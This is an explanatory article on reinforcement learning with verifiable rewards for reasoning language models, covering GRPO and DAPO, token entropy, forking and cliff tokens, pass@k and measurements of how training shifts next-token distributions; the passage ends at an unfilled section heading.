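# Forking tokens and entropy collapse: what reinforcement learning changes in a reasoning model

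## What are token entropy, policy entropy and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and programming exercises. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate human judgements of quality. RLVR replaces the reward model with the answer-checking program.

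The method can raise scores a great deal. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers can't tell from a score which of the model's predictions changed or by how much, so they examine the predictions themselves, using a few quantities from information theory.

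### Next-token prediction and the base model

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. From the problem and everything written so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(z_{t,j}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_{t,k}/T)}$$

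Here $z_{t,j}$ is the logit of token $j$ at position $t$, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. The model samples the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position.

At $T=1$, each token is sampled from the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. For example, four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at $T=1$ have probabilities of about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 at $T=0.5$. Temperature doesn't change the model's weights. Many evaluations also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest.

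The base model is the pretrained language model before any reinforcement learning. It has learned to continue text, and because much text contains worked solutions, it can already produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from such a model, using a short template to prompt it to reason before answering and giving it no human-written solutions to copy. Any difference between the two models must therefore come from the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, the company's more readable model, also went through supervised training on example responses, so comparing it with its base model would mix the effects of both kinds of training.

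In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token. It is usually written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights.

### One step of training

For a problem $q$, the current policy samples a group of $G$ responses. DeepSeek sampled 16 per problem at temperature 1. Because sampling is random, some responses may reach the right answer while others do not.

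The checking program then assigns a reward $R_i$ to each response. For mathematics, DeepSeek's program looks for the final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. For code, it runs the submitted program against test cases. Nobody grades the reasoning that leads to the answer. The check can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model it as a noisy signal in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

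Next the algorithm turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response did than expected, and it sets the direction and size of the update. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) estimates the expected reward with a separate value network, typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and uses the group itself as the yardstick:

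$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. Each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or +1 and −1, because the normalisation removes the scale. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing.

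Every token of a response receives the same advantage. If a correct response has 3,000 tokens and 1,000 of them pursue a false start that it later abandons, all 3,000 still get +1.73 in the example with four correct responses. In the same example, every token of an incorrect response gets −0.58, even if the only error is in the last line. *DeepSeekMath* also reports experiments that score individual reasoning steps, but these need a trained model to do the scoring. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes one reward per response as the standard form of RLVR.

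So the reward doesn't show which tokens mattered. Training can separate them only over many responses, where the pushes on a choice roughly cancel if it appears equally often in right and wrong responses, and add up to a net upward push if it improves the odds of a right one. Tokens with the same advantage can also get pushes of different sizes. Under the softmax, the push on a sampled token's own logit is proportional to one minus its current probability, so a token at 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push that a token at 0.5 gets.

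The last stage updates the weights. GRPO gives every token a term $\ell_{i,t}$, averages the terms within each response to get $L_i$, and adjusts $\theta$ to increase the average of the $L_i$ over the group, which is the objective $J$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],\qquad L_i=\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}$$

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

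$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and sampled groups, $o_i$ is the $i$-th response, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$ and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the weights now in training divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that sampled the responses. A ratio of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more probable since the responses were sampled.

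The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. When the advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, so this batch gives no further gradient to raise the token's probability. When the advantage is negative, the gradient that lowers the probability vanishes once the ratio drops below $1-\varepsilon$. Because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the gradient remains if the ratio has moved in the direction opposite to the one the advantage favours, and the update can still correct it.

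Clipping has an effect only when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of responses, because at the first update the two policies are identical and every ratio equals 1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training made 16 updates per batch. *DeepSeekMath* used only one, so clipping had no effect. Most algorithms set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 by default, but DeepSeek set it to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before it is clipped.

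The remaining term, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, penalizes the policy for differing from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model at the start of training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in 2024 and to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

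### What DAPO changes

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, revises GRPO. The name is short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization. Much of the work on token entropy uses DAPO, so its differences from GRPO affect how to interpret the measurements.

The first is clip-higher, in which DAPO keeps the lower clip at 0.2 and raises the upper one from 0.2 to 0.28. With an upper clip of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the update from pushing it higher. A token at 0.9 is never held back, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. An upper clip of 0.28 raises the first token's limit to 0.0128, and this small difference compounds over batches. If every batch used the whole allowance, a token would need 16 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22. DAPO introduced the change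 to keep policy entropy from collapsing, and left the lower clip alone because increasing it could drive improbable tokens to zero.

DAPO also removes the KL penalty, on the reasoning that a model learning long chains of thought will move far from its starting point anyway. It also uses dynamic sampling, which discards every problem on which all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong, because those groups yield zero advantage, and draws more problems until the batch is full of ones with mixed results.

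DAPO makes two further changes, both related to length. It weights all tokens in the batch equally, whereas GRPO averages the loss within each response first, which gives a token in a 200-token response ten times the weight of one in a 2,000-token response. DAPO also penalises responses that exceed a length limit, and the penalty grows with the excess.

With Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024 and the full DAPO recipe reached 50%. The group added its changes one after another. Clip-higher raised the score from 36% to 38%, and dynamic sampling, added last, raised it from 42% to 50%. Because each change was added on top of the earlier ones, these gains don't show how much each would have brought on its own. The group also rewrote its training problems so that every answer is a whole number, which prevents some parsing errors that cause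 answers to be marked incorrectly.

Newer algorithms mostly change the clip. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) lists several, including CISPO and SAPO, which soften the hard cut-off. The model in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) was trained with GSPO, which applies one ratio to a whole response instead of one per token.

### Token entropy and policy entropy

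Entropy measures uncertainty. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define the token entropy at position $t$ as

$$H_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p_{t,j}$ the probability of token $j$ from the softmax formula above. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all tokens are equally likely.

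If four candidate tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is roughly 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

Token entropy is a property of a position in the response, not of the token sampled there. Wang and colleagues point out that the same token can appear at two positions with different entropies, since each value is computed from the whole distribution at that position. "High-entropy token" is shorthand for a token at a high-entropy position. Entropy also depends on the softmax temperature. In the 1.28-nat example, it falls to about 1.08 nats at $T=0.5$, with no change to the model. Comparisons between models therefore need a fixed temperature.

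Policy entropy is the average of token entropy over the positions of many sampled responses. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes it on batches of training problems, averaging first within each response and then across problems. This gives one number per training step, which is easy to track over a run. However, the same average can come from mild uncertainty at every position or from strong uncertainty at a few.

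The entropy of whole responses measures how unpredictable the complete text is. It equals the expected sum of the token entropies in a response, whereas policy entropy is their mean. The sum depends on length, so it can rise while policy entropy falls. For example, responses of 1,000 tokens at 0.20 nats per token have a total entropy of 200 nats. If the responses grow to 2,000 tokens at 0.15 nats per token, policy entropy falls by a quarter, but the total rises by half, to 300 nats. This can matter in practice, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. Neither quantity measures the number of distinct ideas, because two solutions that make the same argument in different words count as different responses.

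### Jensen–Shannon divergence

To find where training changed a model, one has to compare the next-token distributions of the base and trained models after the same preceding text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, does this by taking responses from the trained model and computing both models' distributions at every position. If each model wrote its own response, the texts would diverge after the first differing token, and later positions would no longer be comparable. Because the text comes from the trained model, the comparison includes places that the base model might seldom have reached by itself.

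For the distance between the two distributions, call them $P$ and $Q$, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j}$$

$M$ is the midpoint of the two distributions, and the formula averages their KL divergences from it. The result is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, when they have no token in common. Plain KL divergence depends on which model comes first, and it becomes infinite if one model gives zero probability to a token that the other can produce. Top-p sampling can easily cause this because it sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

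Training can make a model's next-token distribution diverge from the base model's without changing its entropy. Suppose the only possible continuations are "so" and "but", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the base model and 0.1 and 0.9 after training. Entropy is about 0.33 nats in both cases, since it doesn't depend on which token has which probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, however, is about 0.37 nats, more than half its maximum, and the text will usually continue differently. Any change in entropy implies some divergence, but a study that tracked only entropy would miss this swap.

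### Pass@k

The last measure concerns answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy; the ByteDance group estimated it on AIME by averaging over 32 samples per problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in common use. One samples $n$ responses, with $n$ at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

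$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ responses that contain no correct response. With 2 correct responses out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent. It also assumes that $n$ is reasonably large relative to $k$, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples for values of $k$ up to 100.

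The code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature depended on $k$, the number of samples per problem. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100. Variety helps when $k$ is large, because one correct response is enough and failures don't lower the score. Pass@1 depends only on how much probability the model puts on correct responses, so a change to the model can raise one score and lower the other.

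After RLVR, a model's next-token distributions differ clearly from its base model's at only a small share of positions. In many runs, policy entropy also drops rapidly towards zero during training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

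## Which tokens are decision points in a chain of thought?

At most positions in a chain of thought, a reasoning model gives one token nearly all the probability. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at temperature 1, and computed the token entropy at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of them, which means the model gave one token a probability above about 99.8%. The entropy exceeded 0.672 nats at only 20% of positions.

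The top fifth begins at 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens (0.673). An even choice has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. The threshold is the 80th percentile of this sample, so another model or set of problems would have a different one. Qwen3-8B had already finished its training as a reasoning model, so the figures don't describe a base model.

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. Policy entropy is an average over token positions, so it mostly reflects the minority with higher entropy.

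Wang and colleagues averaged each token's entropy over all the places where the model sampled it, leaving out rare tokens, to see which words occur at uncertain positions. The tokens with the highest averages include "wait", "however" and "unless", which mark a change of direction; "thus" and "because", which link steps; and "suppose", "assume" and "define", which set up a derivation. Word endings, fragments of source code and pieces of mathematical expressions have the lowest averages. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found significantly higher average entropy for words such as "first", "recall" and "thus" than for the remaining tokens.

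Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they thought these were the points where reasoning can branch. They tested this by changing the sampling temperature.

### The split-temperature experiment

In the experiment, Wang and colleagues used one temperature, $T_{\text{high}}$, at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another, $T_{\text{low}}$, everywhere else. They held one at 1, varied the other, and recorded the average score on the two AIME sets. Lowering $T_{\text{high}}$ reduced the score much more than lowering $T_{\text{low}}$ did. Raising $T_{\text{low}}$ could make the model write nonsense and gave much worse results than raising $T_{\text{high}}$. They concluded that forking tokens benefit from a relatively high temperature.

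Part of this pattern follows from how temperature works. Suppose one token has probability 0.99 and a hundred others share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the first token's probability drops to about 0.5, so half the time the model writes a token whose original probability was only 0.0001. Two equally likely tokens, by contrast, stay equally likely at any temperature. The low-entropy group also has four times as many positions, and one stray token in the middle of a formula can ruin a solution. Raising $T_{\text{low}}$ would therefore do damage even if every high-entropy position were a choice between synonyms.

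The drop in accuracy from lowering $T_{\text{high}}$ is better evidence. If the choices at uncertain positions made no difference, making them more predictable shouldn't reduce accuracy. But the experiment changes thousands of positions at once, so we can't tell which of them matter. We also can't tell from the scores whether the model lost good lines of reasoning or, for example, got stuck in repetition more often.

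### Testing whether a token changes the answer

"Fork" can mean a position where the model is uncertain about the next token, or a position where the choice of token changes the final answer. Token entropy measures the uncertainty. Measuring the effect on the answer requires trying different tokens at that position, continuing the text from each, and comparing the final answers.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5. They started from one complete response and worked through it position by position. At each position they kept the preceding text fixed and took up to ten candidate tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. They put each candidate in place, sampled 30 continuations and extracted the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after candidate $w$ at position $t$, the distribution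 before the model has chosen is

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the problem and the text so far. A large difference between the $o_{t,w}$ of two candidates means that the choice matters. A sudden change in $o_t$ along the response marks a place where the token actually written changed the likely answer.

In one response, the model was asked to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", after which nearly all continuations answered Mia Sara. In a physics problem, the model wrote an equation that works out to the correct answer, 8.9 m/s², but then gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" only 29%, and wrote 9.8. Entropy there was at least about 1 nat, so this position was a fork in both senses. Another fork occurred in a word problem, where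 the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or "by".

Many responses contain no such fork. The group's statistical test detected at least one abrupt change in 27% of responses to grade-school maths problems, 63% of responses to a task of joining the last letters of names, and none of the responses to a coin-flip task.

Estimates from 30 continuations are also noisy. If half of the possible continuations end in a given answer, the standard error is 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 continuations per candidate on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two of them. As the samples increased, most of the apparent jumps disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp forks. The noise shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected from random sampling. The 2024 paper had described GPT-3.5's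 uncertainty as chaotic, and some of that was probably sampling noise, though the later experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models instead of GPT-3.5.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since the 2026 experiments took 1.77 billion tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a test that needs less computation. It masks one token in a finished response and measures how far the model's predicted answer shifts. But the rest of the text stays in place, so if a token led the model into an error and later lines already work out the consequences, masking that token may barely change the prediction.

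In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which an incorrect solution becomes unrecoverable. They took 200 incorrect solutions by the base version of Llama-3-8B and sampled 64 continuations from every token. They defined the critical token as the first one from which no continuation was correct, provided that the success rate stayed below 5% for all later tokens. They found such a token in 199 of the 200 solutions. In one example, the model had written "owed" where "paid" would often have led to the right answer.

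They then blocked the critical token and made the model choose another. The success rate rose from zero to about 30% with one sample, and to above 90% when one correct answer in 64 samples counted as success. In 65% of the grade-school solutions and 87% of the harder ones, the critical token wasn't the mistake that a human annotator had marked. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar search for tokens that change the success rate. It also notes that many of these tokens lead the model into an approach it is less likely to complete correctly, without being errors themselves.

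### Uncertain but harmless: "so" against "thus"

Suppose a model has finished a calculation and gives "so" and "thus" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.693 nats, enough to place this position in Wang and colleagues' top 20%. If 70% of continuations are correct after either word, though, the choice between them doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a similar case, "company" versus "company's", and uses continuations to remove such positions from a list of high-entropy candidates.

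The effect of a response's first token on accuracy can depend on the model. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its solutions to grade-school problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens, and accuracy hardly changed. But in the base model, accuracy declined as the first token became less likely.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, give a way to separate uncertainty about wording from other uncertainty. They divide the vocabulary into a list of connectives and formatting tokens and a second group containing everything else, which they call content. If $s$ is the total probability of the listed tokens, the entropy at a position splits exactly:

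$$H=H_b(s)+s\,H^{S}+(1-s)\,H^{C}$$

$H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a listed token comes next, $H^S$ is the uncertainty about which listed token, and $H^C$ is the uncertainty about which content token. In the "so" and "thus" example, $s$ is 1 and all the entropy comes from $H^S$.

The choice of connective can still matter. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its responses), the connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token. "Wait" and "so" tend to introduce different sentences. But a different next word can lead to the same answer, and Papamichalis and Ruane didn't measure how often it does.

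### Certain but fatal: a wrong digit

In an example from *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B factorizes 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13. The first 7 should be a 3, and most continuations after it are wrong. If a model made the same error while giving "7" a probability of 0.99 and "3" a probability of 0.01, the entropy at that position would be only 0.056 nats, so a search for high-entropy tokens would miss it.

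Comparing success before and after the token would also miss it. Say 2% of continuations succeed after "7" and 90% after "3". Before the model writes either digit, its chance of success is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90%, or 2.9%. Writing "7" lowers it by less than one point, because the model was almost sure to write it anyway. In general, if token $w$ has probability $p_w$ and $s_w$ is the chance of success after it, then

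$$s_{\text{before}}-s_w=\sum_{v\ne w}p_v\,(s_v-s_w)\le 1-p_w$$

A token with 99% probability can therefore reduce the chance of success by at most one percentage point. Only forced substitution reveals the 88-point gap between the digits. Forking Paths Analysis wouldn't test the "3" either, because its probability is below 5%.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses forced substitution on correct solutions. The method replaces a token with the next most probable alternatives in turn and marks the original as critical if none of the reasonable ones leads to the right answer. This can find a digit that the model confidently gets right but that would make the answer wrong if it changed. However, the method may test text the model would almost never write. In the factorization example, there is only about a 15% chance that at least one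 of 16 responses sampled from that position would have a "3" there.

### Measuring both on the same traces

Ko and colleagues measured both entropy and success rate. For each of 230 maths problems, they took one response from each of seven instruction-tuned models and sampled 64 continuations from every position, stopping early when a response looked beyond recovery. They call a token a cliff if the estimated success rate falls there by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for noise, in practice at least 18 points.

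The 1,610 responses contained 709 cliffs, fewer than one for every two responses. A response of 300 tokens has 60 positions in its top 20% by entropy, so the great majority of high-entropy tokens can't be cliffs. Smaller drops, improvements and switches from one wrong answer to another don't count as cliffs, so the total leaves out some tokens that change the outcome.

Ko and colleagues then sorted the tokens by whether the model was nearly certain (entropy below 0.056 nats) and whether it had sampled its most probable token.

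| Tokens | Nearly certain, top choice | Uncertain, top choice | Uncertain, lower-ranked choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, cliffs | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 69.1% | 27.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cliffs | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all tokens | 66.8% | 28.3% | 4.8% |

Lower-ranked choices are much more common among cliffs than among tokens in general, so uncertainty is associated with damage to the answer. The inequality above rules out Ko and colleagues' interpretation of the 47.9% as failures that Qwen3-8B commits with near certainty. Entropy below 0.056 nats means a probability above 99%, and such a token can't lower success by 18 points.

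Noise is the more likely explanation. When the true success rate is 50%, two estimates from 64 continuations each differ by enough to count as a cliff roughly 3 times in 1,000, and the group compared every pair of neighbouring positions. When they compared success only at the ends of four-token chunks, they found only 41% of the cliffs. They attribute the missing cliffs to success rates that recover quickly, but a drop caused by a single unlucky estimate would also disappear by the next token.

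Their follow-up experiment also supports this. They deleted the first cliff in each incorrect response and sampled new continuations, which can't help if the model has a 99% chance of writing the same token again. On the MATH500 problems, deletion raised the single-sample success rate from 27% to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 34% to 45%, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

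The inequality also explains some of the association between entropy and cliffs. If the model samples its top choice and the true success rate falls by 18 points, that choice had a probability of at most 82%, and the entropy was at least 0.47 nats. A before-and-after comparison will therefore find mostly high-entropy forks, since it can rarely detect low-entropy ones.

There is less evidence from altering tokens directly. *TIDE* (2026) multiplies entropy by a second token-level signal and perturbs the 5% of tokens with the highest scores. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points when a random 5% were perturbed. Including entropy made the score better at finding pivotal tokens, but the experiment doesn't show how well entropy alone would find them.

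### What the word lists can show

The word lists show that "wait" and "suppose" tend to appear at high-entropy positions, but not that most high-entropy positions contain such words. In the distilled model that Papamichalis and Ruane tested on MATH500 problems, connectives and formatting tokens filled only 33% of the top 20% of positions by entropy. They were only slightly overrepresented there, since the model gave them an average probability of 28% over all positions. Including formatting tokens may hide a stronger effect among the connectives, and the largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters.

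*HTPO* (2026), which reproduces the word lists, notes that "therefore", "since" and "but" sometimes occur among the low-entropy tokens too.

The lists also can't show which tokens decide the answer. Lin and colleagues classified 100 critical tokens from solutions to grade-school math problems and 100 from solutions to harder ones. Numbers and operators made up 45 of the first group and 56 of the second, while function words, which include most connectives, made up 18 and 23. Pieces of formulas account for about half of these critical tokens, even though they have low entropy on average. Lin and colleagues didn't report the entropy at those positions, so some of the numbers and operators may have been uncertain choices.

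Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, found another reason not to equate low entropy with unimportance. They removed parts of finished reasoning traces and had six models answer from what remained. Keeping the highest-entropy sentences worked no better than keeping random ones. On maths problems, keeping only the numbers, along with their internal activations from the full trace, nearly restored the original accuracy with 10–20% of the tokens. Numbers have low entropy partly because there are only ten digits to choose from. The experiment tests which parts of a finished trace a model needs to state the answer, not which choices led to that answer.

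Some training methods use word lists to define which tokens are important. *ARES* (2025) counts a token as high-entropy only if it is in the top 5% by entropy and on a fixed list of words such as "but" and "therefore". Digits are excluded, so a wrong digit wouldn't count even if the model was unsure of it.

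## How many token distributions does reinforcement learning change, and which ones?

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, ICLR 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of how much RLVR changes a model's next-token predictions. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one using DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, using GRPO with tighter limits on how far the policy could move.

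The team sampled 32 responses to each AIME problem from the trained model (temperature 1, top-p 0.7) and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and at more than 98% under SimpleRL.

The base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 8%, compared with about 26% after SimpleRL training and about 45% after DAPO. DAPO also changed more positions, but the two trained models had different training data, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of these differences. For a cleaner comparison, the team trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, once with the upper clip at 0.28 and once at 0.2. The run with the tighter clip of 0.2 changed fewer positions than the other run, but it changed the most affected ones more.

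The team computed the divergences after top-p truncation, to compare the distributions that the models sample from. Truncation can hide a change, because with top-p at 0.7, a token with a probability of 0.7 or more is the only one left. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the base model gives one of them 0.71 and the trained model gives it 0.999, the divergence is zero after truncation, but would be about 0.11 nats without it. Truncation can also exaggerate a change. If the base model gives the token 0.69 and the trained model gives it 0.71, the base model keeps both tokens and the trained model keeps one, which raises the divergence from almost zero to 0.12 nats. When the team repeated the calculation on AIME 2025 with estimates of the full distributions, the great majority of positions still had a divergence near zero.

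The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, which had trained for nearly twice as many steps as the 7B model, and in Mistral-Small-24B, from a different developer. It also held for Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### From single tokens to whole responses

A small share of positions can be a large number of tokens. In a 4,000-token response, 17% is 680 positions. The differences also add up. The appendix of *Sparse but Critical* includes a proof that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each position:

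$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the trained model's distribution over responses, $Q$ is the base model's, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are their next-token distributions after the text $x_{<t}$. Two models can have similar next-token distributions at nearly every position and still write very different responses. If the average divergence is only 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 30 nats over 3,000 tokens, so a typical response from the trained model is about $e^{30}$, or ten trillion, times less probable under the base model.

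### Where the changes are

Averaged over many responses, divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end. The team attributes the early peak to the choice of approach and the late rise to changes in how the model formats its answer and stops. In any single response, high values occurred sporadically throughout.

At high-divergence positions, the model often wrote common function words, words associated with reasoning and some fragments of equations. Low-divergence positions were mostly numerals, operators and other mathematical notation. However, the word alone is a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models' predictions were almost the same at most places where the model wrote it.

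To see how the changes develop, the team compared checkpoints from a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the base model. They used the final model's responses for every comparison, so the text stayed fixed. Divergence rose throughout the run, and the 95th and 99th percentiles rose faster than the lower ones. Training therefore kept adding to the changes at a small minority of positions, while most positions changed little.

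The team also computed the Jaccard overlap between the set of divergent positions at each checkpoint and the set at the end of training. This is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap rose slowly at first and then sharply near the end. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because the final checkpoint overlaps completely with itself, and a position whose divergence grows steadily enters the set only when it passes the threshold.

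### What the trained model prefers at divergent positions

The team selected positions with a divergence above 0.1 nats for a closer look. With only two candidate tokens, a shift from 50–50 to 90–10 or from 99–1 to 70–30 gives a divergence of about 0.10 nats.

At about 30% of these divergent positions, the base and trained models had the same most likely token, and training had changed only the probabilities. Across all divergent positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL.

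Rank is a lenient test because a token can rank third and still be very unlikely. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.98, its third choice has a probability of at most 0.01. So the team also checked the probabilities. At divergent positions, only about 5% of the trained model's first choices had a base probability below 0.01 under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL.

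That 5% is less than 1% of all positions, but it could still be as many as 34 tokens in a 4,000-token response. Clipping seems to affect the number, since the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the looser clip had more of these promotions. According to the team's plain-language summary of *Sparse but Critical*, the extent to which training introduces new tokens also varies across methods. The paper leaves open whether the rare promotions matter for reasoning. A high overlap between the two models' candidate tokens can't settle whether training creates new behaviour, because a new solution can consist entirely of tokens that were each plausible on their own.

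With the tighter clip, the trained model's first choices agreed more with the base model's, but its third choice was more often a token the base model had ranked low. The team suggests that this has little practical effect. Entropy was much lower in this version, so the top one or two tokens had most of the probability and the model would seldom sample the third.

### Are the changed positions the uncertain ones?

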